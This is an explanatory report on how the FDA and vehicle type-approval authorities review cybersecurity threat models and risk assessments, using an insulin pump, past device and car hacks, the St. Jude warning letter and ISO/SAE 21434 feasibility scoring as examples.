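# How regulators review cybersecurity threat models for medical devices and road vehicles, and what AI regulators could borrow

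## What a threat model is and how regulators approve devices and vehicles

A threat model is a written analysis of how someone could attack a system, which parts they could attack through, what harm they could do, and what counters each attack. Engineers have used threat modelling for more than 25 years, mostly to guide their own designs, but regulators in two industries now read the results. Makers of connected medical devices in the United States send their threat models to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a device goes on sale. Makers of road vehicles show theirs to a national vehicle authority in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155 ("Regulation 155"), an international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Either regulator can keep a product off the market, so governments that want similar power over AI developers have two working precedents.

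Regulation 155 itself requires a risk assessment for vehicles. For medical devices in the US, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires "reasonable assurance" that an internet-capable device is secure, and FDA guidance recommends a threat model as a way to show this.

### A threat model for an insulin pump

Adam Shostack, a security engineer who wrote a standard book on threat modelling, reduces it to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about each problem, and whether the work was good enough. MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which is FDA-funded but not official guidance, applies these questions to a fictional ankle monitor that sends readings to a phone app and on to a cloud server. An insulin pump with the same layout is a better small example because it acts on the body rather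 than only measuring it.

Suppose the patient wears the pump on a belt. A phone app connects to the pump over Bluetooth, shows recent doses and lets the patient order an extra one. The app sends the dose records to the manufacturer's cloud server, where a doctor can read them. The server sends new pump software to the pump through the app. The pump never connects to the server directly.

The analysis starts with the assets. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) adopts a definition of an asset as "anything that has value to an individual or an organization". The pump's most important asset is correct dosing, because an overdose can kill the patient. Its other assets include the software that controls the pump, the secret keys that prove who is sending a command, and the patient's records.

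The designers next draw trust boundaries, which are closed lines on the system diagram, wherever they want a check on what passes between the parts inside and everything outside. The pump, the app and the server each get one. The phone that runs the app, the app store and the doctor's computer lie outside all three because the manufacturer doesn't control them. A boundary inside the pump, between the radio and the controller that drives the motor, is also useful because the team then has to work out what happens to the rest of the device if the Bluetooth software crashes. MITRE and MDIC draw a similar internal boundary for their ankle monitor.

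Many teams look for threats by going through the diagram with a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. For the ankle monitor itself, a first round of brainstorming found six threats but none under repudiation or information disclosure, which MITRE and MDIC take as a sign that the team probably has more work to do. A full model of the pump would include many more threats than the three here.

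A stranger within radio range could pose as the patient's phone and order a large dose. As a countermeasure, the pump obeys only a phone that the patient has paired with it by pressing a button on the pump, and every command must carry a cryptographic proof of origin. The residual risk, which is what remains after countermeasures, is that someone nearby during pairing might still get in. Real pumps have had both problems. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that an unauthorised person nearby could connect to certain pumps wirelessly and make them deliver too much insulin or none. *Medtronic Insulin Pump System Has Cybersecurity Vulnerability, FDA Says*, in the trade publication 24x7 Magazine, later reported a flaw in the MiniMed 600 series that an attacker could use only while the pump was pairing with other components. FDA had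 no reports of harm from either.

An intruder could also take over the cloud server and send out altered pump software. To prevent this, the pump installs only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and the manufacturer keeps the signing key on a machine with no connection to the server. An insider or a thief could still get the key and use it to compromise every pump at once. Leaving out the update channel would remove this threat, but the manufacturer could then not fix flaws by updating the software. Medtronic had no way to update the pumps covered by the 2019 warning, so FDA told patients to replace them.

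The last threat is a cruder attack in which someone floods the pump's radio with bogus pairing requests until the radio crashes or the battery runs down. In response, the designers let the motor controller run on its own, so that it keeps delivering the programmed background dose, and make the pump switch off its radio and sound an alarm. The patient still loses the app for a while and has to use the buttons.

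All of these countermeasures mitigate a threat. A manufacturer can also eliminate the threat (such as by removing remote dosing from the app), accept it, or transfer it to someone else (such as by telling patients to pair the pump only at home). FDA recommends transfer only where the manufacturer has assessed the risk and explained it to users, and wants manufacturers to consider whether the user, who may be a patient, can handle it.

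A good threat model also states where protection stops. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) point out in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that the document can show which attacks the designers did not aim to prevent, such as those by someone with physical access. For example, anyone holding the pump can press its buttons. If the threat model records that the designers accepted this risk, a reviewer can see the decision and disagree with it.

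### Risk assessments and penetration tests

Manufacturers rank the threats in a separate security risk assessment. They rate each threat before and after countermeasures and decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. In the example of the stranger's overdose, the countermeasure makes the attack much harder but leaves the harm just as severe. The attack once needed only a radio and some skill, and now it needs somebody present during a few minutes of pairing. FDA recommends that manufacturers submit their scoring method and their criteria for an acceptable risk along with the scores. The vehicle industry combines the threat model and the rating in a single exercise, the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which the standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out.

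In a penetration test, testers spend a fixed time trying to break into the product itself, then report what they managed to do. They might record a genuine dose command to the pump and play it back later. If the pump delivers the dose, the countermeasure in the threat model does not work as described. If they get in through a service port that nobody drew on the diagram, a threat is missing from the model.

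A failed break-in is much weaker evidence than a successful one. MITRE and MDIC caution that passing a test shows only that the device withstood the threats the testers tried, in the way they tried them. They also warn that testers without good documentation can lose time learning how the system works. A reviewer who has only a clean test report can't easily tell what the testers left out, but one who also has the threat model can check whether each threat has a matching test.

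### Why safety analysis leaves attacks out

Medical device makers already had a method for dealing with hazards, set out in the standard ISO 14971. It estimates a risk from the severity of a harm and the probability that it occurs. This works well for random failures because makers can measure how often they happen, for example by running enough pump motors until they wear out.

No comparable experiment exists for attackers. FDA believes nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, so it recommends that manufacturers assess exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a weakness.

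The agency's guidance illustrates the difference with a software fault that a clinician sets off by accident during normal use. The fault happens only occasionally, so a safety analysis may reasonably accept it, but an attacker who finds it can set it off continuously. Suppose that one particular garbled radio message freezes the pump's delivery for ten seconds, and that interference produces this message about once a year. Ten seconds a year without insulin harms nobody. But the once-a-year rate applies only to interference, and an attacker who sends the message every ten seconds can stop the pump for as long as they stay in range.

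Safety engineers also assume that safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, then under this assumption both fail together about one time in a million. That calculation doesn't hold for attacks, because someone who has defeated the first safeguard will then attack the second. Attacks can also affect many devices at once, whereas wear usually causes devices to fail one at a time. FDA gives the example of bedside monitors on one hospital network all restarting at once, with too few staff to watch every patient.

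Safety analysis is still necessary. FDA recommends separate safety and security risk assessments, linked so that a fix in one does not create a hazard in the other. For example, a pump that locks after five wrong codes hinders an attacker but may also lock out a patient trying to cancel a dose.

### How FDA authorises a device

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most Class II (moderate-risk) devices take the 510(k) route, according to *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023), a guide from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market.

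Some low-to-moderate-risk devices are too novel to have a predicate. The maker of such a device can file a De Novo request, and FDA then judges the device on its own merits. If FDA grants the request, it creates a new category, and later manufacturers can use the device as their predicate.

Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need premarket approval (PMA). According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, this is the most stringent type of application the agency requires. It requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The steps in FDA's *PMA Review Process* are a completeness check, an in-depth review by agency staff, a recommendation from an advisory committee, and the final decision. The cybersecurity guidance covers all of these routes, so the pump's submission would include a threat model whichever route applied.

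FDA's own staff review the submission. Under FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, the agency sends the file to the office that handles that type of device, where a lead reviewer takes charge of it. Within 60 days of receiving the file, the reviewer should tell the manufacturer how the review will proceed. If the deficiencies look small, the reviewer and the manufacturer resolve them while the review continues. Otherwise, the reviewer sends an additional-information letter, which lists the deficiencies and stops the review clock.

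The manufacturer then has 180 calendar days to answer every item, and FDA grants no extensions. If a complete answer does not arrive in time, the agency treats the submission as withdrawn and deletes it, and the manufacturer has to file a new one. NIH's *Additional Information Requests* (2024) tells applicants to send the new data with a letter that summarises their response to each deficiency separately, and to ask early if they want FDA's opinion on a planned fix.

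Stopping the clock can make a manufacturer wait much longer than FDA's review goal. FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days, and its *De Novo Classification Request* gives a goal of 150 days for that route, but neither count includes time on hold. Suppose the letter goes out on day 60, the manufacturer spends 150 days reworking its threat model, and FDA decides 30 days after that. FDA has met its 90-day goal, but the manufacturer has waited 240 days to sell the device.

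At the end of a 510(k) review, FDA decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. If it is, the device is "cleared". A manufacturer whose device fails for lack of a predicate can still file a De Novo request. If FDA declines that request, the device stays in Class III and the manufacturer may not legally sell it. The manufacturer can then collect more evidence and file again, or apply for a PMA.

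### How countries approve a vehicle

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a new vehicle design needs type approval before it goes on sale. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the relevant administrative and technical requirements. After approval, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity stating that a vehicle it has built matches the approved type.

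The approval authority is a national body, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, that can issue, refuse or withdraw approvals. It also designates technical services, the organisations that carry out tests and inspections for it. Many of these are private testing companies, so the first outsider to read a vehicle's threat analysis may well be an engineer at a testing company. FDA uses its own reviewers instead.

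Approvals cross borders because of the 1958 Agreement, a treaty under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Its members write common vehicle regulations, and each country chooses which ones to apply. A country that applies a regulation must accept approvals that any other country has granted under it, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. If the Dutch authority approves a car under Regulation 155, Japan does not examine the car's cybersecurity again. (Regulation 155 also requires a certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, its processes for handling cyber risk.)

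Mutual recognition means that manufacturers don't need a separate review in every market. It also makes each authority depend on the diligence of the others, because a manufacturer has some choice about where to apply, and a lenient approval in one country gives it access to the other markets. As a safeguard, the treaty lets a country that finds noncompliant vehicles alert the authority that approved them and ban their sale until the manufacturer makes them comply.

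The United States has not joined the 1958 Agreement and has no type approval. Vehicle makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls, but no US authority reviews a vehicle's threat model before sale. A US carmaker that exports to Germany still has to satisfy a European authority about its threat analysis.

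The table sets FDA review beside type approval under Regulation 155.

| | Medical devices in the United States | Vehicles in countries that apply Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the document | FDA staff under a lead reviewer | A technical service and the approval authority |
| When | During review of the premarket submission, before the device goes on sale | Before type approval, and so before vehicles of that type go on sale |
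| With what power | FDA can stop the clock with an additional-information letter, and can refuse to authorise the device for the US market | The authority can refuse or withdraw approval; an approval it grants counts in every country that applies the regulation |

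## 2008 to 2017: Demonstrated attacks bring in the safety regulators

FDA had the power to keep a device off the market long before it considered deliberate attacks by hackers. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, examined how FDA had reviewed an implantable defibrillator in 2001 and an insulin pump in 2006. In both reviews, FDA considered accidental threats, such as radio interference, in several areas, including risk assessment, but did not consider deliberate attacks in any area. FDA told GAO that until recently it had not seen such attacks as a realistic possibility.

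Carmakers had made the same assumption with more reason, because cars used to have no network connection, and anyone close enough to tamper with the computers could also do serious damage by hand. Between 2008 and 2015, researchers attacked real medical devices and cars and showed that the assumption no longer held in either industry.

### A defibrillator and an insulin pump

An implantable defibrillator sits under the collarbone, monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio with a unit called a programmer. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues recorded the radio traffic between a Medtronic defibrillator and its programmer until they understood enough to send their own commands. They mainly used a software radio, a general-purpose radio that runs from a computer.

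The defibrillator sent the patient's name and diagnosis unencrypted and accepted commands without checking who sent them. The researchers changed its settings, switched therapies off and made it deliver a shock. They also found a way to keep its radio active, which could drain the battery. But they tested only one model, outside any patient's body and from a few centimetres away, and they did not try to extend the range. They knew of no case in which an attacker had harmed a patient. The New York Times called the threat "largely theoretical" in its story on the study, the opening of which appears in IEEE's *News Bits* (2008).

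At the Black Hat security conference in August 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that he could send commands to the insulin pump he wore and disable it by radio. According to SC Media's *Black Hat*, the attack required only the pump's serial number and worked from up to about 150 feet away, a much greater distance than three years earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2011-3386* (2011), the official record of the flaw, lists four Medtronic Paradigm models and notes that an attacker could change the size of a dose.

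Medtronic disputed the flaw's severity, calling the risk of deliberate tampering "extremely low" and arguing that patients would hear the pump's tones and could step in. It also knew of no attacks outside research, but the flaw had been public for only three weeks, so this was weak evidence. *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk* (Robertson, 2011) reported that Radcliffe himself told patients to keep using their pumps because the attack was hard to carry out. Robertson added that attacks tend to get easier once hackers automate the awkward steps. By October, another researcher had commanded a pump to deliver a lethal dose without knowing its serial number in advance.

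The four models were among the pumps that FDA told patients to replace in 2019, eight years after Radcliffe's talk. The talk had already led two members of Congress to ask GAO for the investigation that resulted in its 2012 report.

### Cars

In 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a computer to the internal network of an ordinary car. They could stop the engine, and could apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Critics replied that an attacker who can get inside a car can simply cut the brake lines.

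The researchers accepted the point and looked for ways in from outside. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues published the results in 2011 in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They broke in through a doctored music CD, the tool that mechanics plug into a car to service it, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls, and the car's built-in mobile phone connection. Each route gave them complete control of the car's computer systems. The computers shared a few internal networks, and some passed messages between networks, so an attacker who took over the CD player could then reach the brakes.

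The phone attack worked at any distance. The team took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both chime with a single command. They also staged a theft of their own car. The hacked software unlocked the doors and started the engine for an accomplice, who drove only a short way forward and back because the team did not want to break the steering lock.

Checkoway and colleagues rated each attack by the effort needed to develop it, the number of cars it could reach and whether the driver would notice. They did not try to estimate the probability of such attacks, because nobody knew of any real ones and they saw no clear way to predict them.

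They also offered an explanation for the flaws, nearly all of which lay where software from one company met software from another. A carmaker typically gives suppliers a specification and buys finished components, often without seeing the source code. Each supplier can test its own part, but the carmaker has trouble checking whether the suppliers made compatible assumptions. The phone flaw arose because the modem software could accept much longer messages than the program next to it was built to handle. A threat model of the modem alone would probably not have revealed the flaw.

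Neither study named the car, and the industry continued to treat remote attacks as a problem it had under control. Valasek and Miller (2015) recall in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that after they took control of a Ford and a Toyota from inside the vehicles, Toyota said it focused on preventing wireless hacking from outside and believed its systems were "robust and secure".

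The two researchers then compared the designs of many models and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. It had many possible entry points, a simple internal network, and features such as automatic parking that let software steer and brake. They got into its entertainment system over the mobile phone network and from there sent commands to the rest of the vehicle. The attack worked on an unmodified Jeep anywhere in the United States.

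In July 2015 the researchers demonstrated the attack on a highway while Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove. They were miles away, Fortune (2015) reported. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The headlines mostly left out that the researchers could take over the steering and disable the brakes only at low speed, because most of the vehicle's computers ignored the more powerful commands above 5 to 10 miles per hour.

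Valasek and Miller reported a first flaw to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014. In May 2015 they told the company that they could reach the flaw over the phone network. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July, Wired published its story on 21 July, and the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles on 24 July. CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) records the recall under an ordinary National Highway Traffic Safety Administration safety-recall number. The United States had no cybersecurity rule for vehicles, so the agency used the same procedure it would use for a faulty airbag.

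### FDA's first guidance and the Symbiq warning

FDA acted before the Jeep recall, issuing draft guidance in June 2013, nine months after GAO released its report, and a final version in October 2014. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014) recommends that manufacturers address security while designing a device, as part of their existing risk analysis. They should identify assets, threats and vulnerabilities, and assess how each could affect the device and its patients. They should then assess how likely someone is to exploit a vulnerability, choose countermeasures, and judge the residual risk against stated criteria.

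The submission should list all the cybersecurity risks, deliberate and accidental, that the manufacturer considered. It should also list and justify the countermeasures, and include a table that links each one to the risk it addresses. A reviewer could use the table to find a risk with no countermeasure, but would have a harder time finding a risk that the manufacturer had never thought of.

Taft's *FDA to Hold Webinar on Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Guidance* (2014), a law firm's notice, described the recommendations as voluntary and non-binding. The guidance also asked for likelihood without giving a method for working it out. A manufacturer could therefore write "extremely low", as Medtronic had about its pumps, and FDA had no agreed yardstick to hold against the answer. (FDA turned to exploitability in its 2016 guidance on devices already in use.)

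The agency next acted on a product already in hospitals, the Symbiq, a bedside pump made by Hospira that fed drugs into a patient's bloodstream. Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone could reach the pump through a hospital's network, take control of it and change the dose. In a safety communication on 31 July 2015, a week after the Jeep recall, FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq and switch to other pumps. Neither FDA nor Hospira knew of an attack on one in a hospital. The advice was easier to give because Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq for unrelated reasons.

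### The St. Jude Medical warning letter

St. Jude Medical made implantable defibrillators and the Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that reads a patient's implant by radio and forwards the data to the doctor. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec published a report on security flaws in these products. Muddy Waters stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell. St. Jude denied the allegations and sued for defamation.

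FDA investigated and confirmed that the transmitter had vulnerabilities, as RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported in January 2017. No one knew of any real attacks, and the government judged in its advisory that an attacker would need a high level of skill. It still scored the severity at 8.9 out of 10, according to the legal news site JD Supra. St. Jude issued a patch the same month, just after Abbott bought the company.

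In February FDA investigators spent ten days inspecting the company's site in Sylmar, California. The inspection led to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), dated 12 April and addressed to Abbott. Two of its findings concern the substance of the company's cybersecurity risk assessments.

Both findings rest on a report dated 2 April 2014, which the company had commissioned from an outside assessor. The company later updated its risk assessments for the transmitter (in May 2014) and the defibrillators (in April 2015). According to FDA, neither update's risk ratings accurately reflected the report's findings. The company rated the risks that remained after countermeasures as acceptable, although the report had concluded that several of them were not adequately controlled.

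The other finding concerns a universal unlock code that St. Jude had built into the defibrillators as a safety measure, for communicating with an implant in an emergency. Halperin and colleagues had described in 2008 how restricting access to an implant for security can conflict with emergency staff's need to reach it at once. The outside report identified the code as a hazard that an attacker could exploit. St. Jude's own procedures required it to check whether any safety measure created a new hazard, but the company recorded the code only as a safety measure and never properly estimated its risk.

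FDA also faulted the company's testing. The transmitter was required to open its network ports, the channels through which it accepts connections, only to authorised interfaces. The company tested that the ports opened for an authorised interface, but its procedures did not require a test that they stayed closed to an unauthorised one. That second test was the one relevant to an attack, since the first showed only that the product worked for its users.

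The last cybersecurity finding concerned the company's response to a third-party report of 25 August 2016, the day Muddy Waters published. The company responded with a new risk assessment and the January patch, but it did not approve a formal corrective action until 7 February 2017, the first day of the inspection. FDA objected that the company had therefore skipped steps in its own procedure. It had not fully investigated the root cause or confirmed that anyone had checked that the patch worked and did not harm the device.

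Most of the letter is about batteries that ran down early, where the company had made a similar mistake. Its supplier had found evidence of a particular electrical fault in some of the returned batteries. St. Jude labelled these cases "unconfirmed" and left them out of its risk estimate, so it underestimated how often the fault occurred. For both the batteries and the unlock code, the company had evidence from an outside expert but did not change the rating in response.

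The letter is an early public example of a regulator rejecting a cybersecurity risk assessment on its substance. FDA did this without a cybersecurity law, under its general quality rules for manufacturers, which required risk analysis as part of checking a design. The letter never cites the 2014 guidance. FDA's investigators compared the company's ratings with its own procedures and a report from its files, and the letter describes no attack that FDA tried itself. This method is strong because the manufacturer can hardly dismiss the evidence, but it works only if the manufacturer has commissioned a candid report and the regulator gets to read it. FDA found the mismatch by inspecting the company about two years after the second assessment, when the products were already on sale.

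Abbott had to reply within 15 business days. FDA warned that it could seize products, seek a court injunction or impose fines, and that it would not approve related Class III devices until the company had corrected the violations. FDA had already called Abbott's first response inadequate on the steps skipped around the January patch and on two failings involving the batteries. It could not yet judge the response on the cybersecurity risk assessments because Abbott had sent no evidence of carrying out the fixes. Abbott told a newspaper that it took the matters seriously and was making progress, Dworetzky (2017) reported in *FDA warns Abbott on heart device battery, cybersecurity issues*. Its shares fell 2 percent on the day the letter became public, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA warns Abbott Labs over heart device problems* (2017).

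In August 2017 the company recalled its pacemakers for a software update. RAPS describes this as the first FDA recall over a cybersecurity risk. FDA approved a similar update for the defibrillators in April 2018, a year after the warning letter and four years after the outside report.

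## 2016 to 2021: Rating attacks by how feasible they are instead of how probable

In 2016, FDA began recommending that device makers rate how easy an attack is instead of how probable it is. The vehicle industry made the same change in August 2021, when it published the standard ISO/SAE 21434.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

If 100,000 insulin pumps have run for ten years without a certain motor fault, the fault's true rate is very probably below three per million pump-years. That estimate stays useful because next year's motors will wear out for the same reasons as last year's.

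Now suppose the same pumps have run for ten years and nobody has attacked one by radio. The arithmetic gives the same tiny rate, but that rate is nearly useless as a forecast. Perhaps nobody has looked for a flaw in the software yet. All the pumps run the same software, so once somebody publishes a working attack, anyone with a suitable radio can repeat it on any of them. Attackers also adapt to defences. If the manufacturer secures the radio, they can try the update server instead, so even a long record of radio attacks would not predict much about future attacks.

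FDA's stated reason is more practical. According to FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), its guidance on devices already in use, the probability of an exploit is often "very difficult" to estimate because of factors such as the complexity of the attack and the availability of attack tools. (The agency's 2026 guidance goes further and rules out such estimates altogether.)

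By convention, device makers with no data on a hazard's probability could already use a reasonable worst-case estimate or set the probability to one, which means assuming that the harm will happen. FDA accepts both. But if every attack has a probability of one, manufacturers can rank them only by severity. An overdose attack that requires a laboratory and six months then ranks the same as one that requires a phone and a minute, and the manufacturer can't tell which to fix first. FDA therefore suggests that manufacturers score exploitability instead.

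Some newer methods still use the word "likelihood", but with a different meaning. *Supporting Cybersecurity Risk Management for Medical Devices via the SECUMAN Ontology* (Diller, Esslinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured format for device makers' security risk files. Its "likelihood factor" combines how exposed the device is with a profile of the attacker, and does not use counts of past incidents.

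### FDA's matrix for devices in use

The 2016 guidance applies when a manufacturer learns of a vulnerability in a device it has already sold. The manufacturer rates how exploitable the vulnerability is and how badly an attack could hurt a patient, then uses the two ratings to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

FDA suggests assessing exploitability with a tool such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scheme for scoring software flaws. The analyst records whether the attacker must touch the device or can work over a network, how complicated the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something first. Other factors, such as whether working attack code exists and whether a fix is available, can change from month to month.

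CVSS also scores the damage an attack does to data and to the availability of a system. FDA lists these scores among the exploitability factors, although they describe consequences. A manufacturer that uses the whole score therefore counts some of the harm twice, once under exploitability and again under severity. FDA does advise manufacturers to consider carefully how much weight to give each factor.

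For severity, FDA offers five levels from the safety standard ISO 14971:

| Level | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional treatment |
| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

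Only physical harm to patients counts here. A leak of medical records does not, although FDA recommends that manufacturers protect them anyway.

The manufacturer then places the vulnerability on a matrix, with exploitability on one axis and severity on the other. FDA concedes that some cases will not be clear-cut, but it still recommends classifying each risk as "controlled" if the residual risk of patient harm is acceptable and "uncontrolled" if it is not. Manufacturers generally don't have to report a fix for a controlled risk, but they must report an uncontrolled risk to FDA unless they meet certain conditions, such as fixing it quickly.

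One of FDA's examples shows how the ratings interact. A researcher publishes attack code for a four-year-old flaw in database software that a manufacturer has used in a laboratory analyser. The attack is easy, but it only lets the attacker read patient data, not change it, so the risk of patient harm is controlled.

The other example appears in FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2017), the slides for a webinar on the guidance. A manufacturer discovers that it has built a known vulnerability into a moderate-risk device. It has no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw and no reports of malfunctions or injuries. The risk still counts as uncontrolled, because an attack could stop the device from doing its essential job and the existing safeguards are too weak. The manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which controls the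 risk until it can send out a patch.

### The seven steps of a TARA

ISO/SAE 21434 covers both new vehicle designs and vehicles already on the road, and its method has more steps. Manufacturers can use it for the risk assessment that Regulation 155 requires. For example, they can apply it to a car's telematics unit, the computer that connects the car to the mobile phone network.

1. **Assets.** The team lists what needs protection and which property of it matters. Here the asset is the stream of messages from the telematics unit to the car's internal network, and the property is integrity, meaning that nobody can forge or alter the messages. The team also describes the damage if the property fails, such as a driver losing the brakes at speed.
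2. **Threat scenarios.** The team works out what could cause that failure. In this case, an attacker takes over the telematics unit and sends false brake commands.
3. **Impact.** The team rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Losing the brakes at speed is severe for safety.
4. **Attack paths.** The team sets out the attacker's route step by step. One path runs over the phone network to a flaw in the unit's modem software, and from there to the brakes. Another starts with a device that somebody plugs into the car's diagnostic port.
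5. **Attack feasibility.** The team rates each path very low, low, medium or high.
6. **Risk value.** The team combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the most feasible one.
7. **Treatment.** The manufacturer can avoid the risk (by removing the remote function), reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it.

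The safety impact rating has to come from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for accidental failures, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). Safety and security engineers therefore use the same scale for injuries, though they no longer share one for likelihood. The financial impact rating covers losses to road users, according to *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025), so a manufacturer that wants to count its own losses has to add a category.

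For the risk value, the standard gives an example matrix, which Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce:

| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a manufacturer shares a risk, or retains it based on an assumption, it records its reasons in a "cybersecurity claim". For example, it might retain the diagnostic-port risk on the assumption that an attacker needs ten minutes alone inside the car. A reviewer can question that assumption, and the manufacturer can watch for evidence against it.

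The matrix is only an example, as are the feasibility scales below. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) says that most vehicle companies use their own adaptations of the method. A risk value of 3 may therefore mean different things at different companies, so a reviewer has to check which scale the company used.

### One attack before and after publication

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed, called attack potential, comes from a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Analysts assign points for five factors: the time an attacker needs to find and exploit the flaw, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the product required, the window of opportunity (how easily the attacker can get access), and the equipment required. Harder attacks get more points, so a total of 0 to 13 is rated high feasibility,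 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose that nobody has yet attacked the telematics unit. The analysts think an expert with specialised equipment and some restricted technical documents would need up to a month to do it. The unit is always online, so the window of opportunity is unlimited. If somebody then publishes a working exploit, a proficient programmer can repeat the attack within a week, using public information and an ordinary laptop.

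| Factor | Before publication | Points | After publication | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month | 4 | Up to one week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | **Medium feasibility** | **17** | **High feasibility** | **4** |

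The impact is severe, so the risk value rises from 4 to 5 although nothing in the car has changed.

A small change in the time estimate would have changed the first rating, because the points for time rise sharply after one month. An attack that takes up to a month scores 4 points for time, but one that takes between one and six months scores 17. If the analysts had guessed five weeks instead of four, the total would have been 30. Feasibility would have been very low, with a risk value of 2, and the manufacturer might have decided to do nothing. The published exploit would then have moved the attack from the lowest rating to the highest.

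An analyst who had correctly foreseen the 2015 Jeep hack and the effort behind it would have rated its feasibility low or very low on this scale. About seven months passed between Valasek and Miller's first report to Fiat Chrysler and their warning that they could reach the flaw over the phone network, which suggests that the whole attack took an expert more than a month. If so, time and expertise alone come to at least 23 points, enough for a low or very low rating.

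Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, trace this problem to the difference between the first attacker, who has to work out the method, and followers, who only repeat it. One of their examples, an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip skip the check on its own software, can get all four feasibility ratings depending on which attacker the analyst has in mind. For the first attacker, it scores 27 points, which is very low feasibility. For a follower, it scores 11 (high) if they own the car or have bought a spare part, 15 (medium) if they work in a repair shop, and 21 (low) if they have to take the part out of a stranger's car unnoticed.

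They propose to rate such attacks by how feasible they are for a follower, unless evidence shows that each new unit would need fresh work. Vehicles often stay in service for well over a decade, so a method has plenty of time to spread. They would also give a manufacturer no credit for a chip's resistance based only on a description of its countermeasures. The manufacturer would need suitable evidence, such as an evaluation report or test results.

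### Rating a device for its whole life

A medical device also has to stay secure for years after FDA reviews it. FDA therefore recommends that, before a device goes on sale, manufacturers either assume the worst case and add suitable countermeasures, or justify a lower exploitability rating that will remain reasonable throughout the device's life.

Under the worst-case option, an insulin pump manufacturer assumes that a stranger trying to order an overdose by radio already has a working attack tool, and designs the pairing process and the cryptography to withstand it. The argument is short and easy for a reviewer to follow. But the manufacturer may add countermeasures against attacks that would have stayed difficult anyway, and some of those countermeasures make the pump harder to use.

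A manufacturer that chooses a lower rating has to predict how feasible the attack will be in the future. It might argue that the attack requires an expensive radio, but equipment tends to get cheaper. Breier and Hou report that tools for voltage glitching, which disrupts a chip by briefly disturbing its power supply, now start at tens of dollars. A better argument would rest on something the manufacturer controls, such as its ability to replace the pump's cryptographic keys if somebody breaks them. A small number of past attacks would not justify the rating, and FDA objects to ratings based on probability in its additional-information letters.

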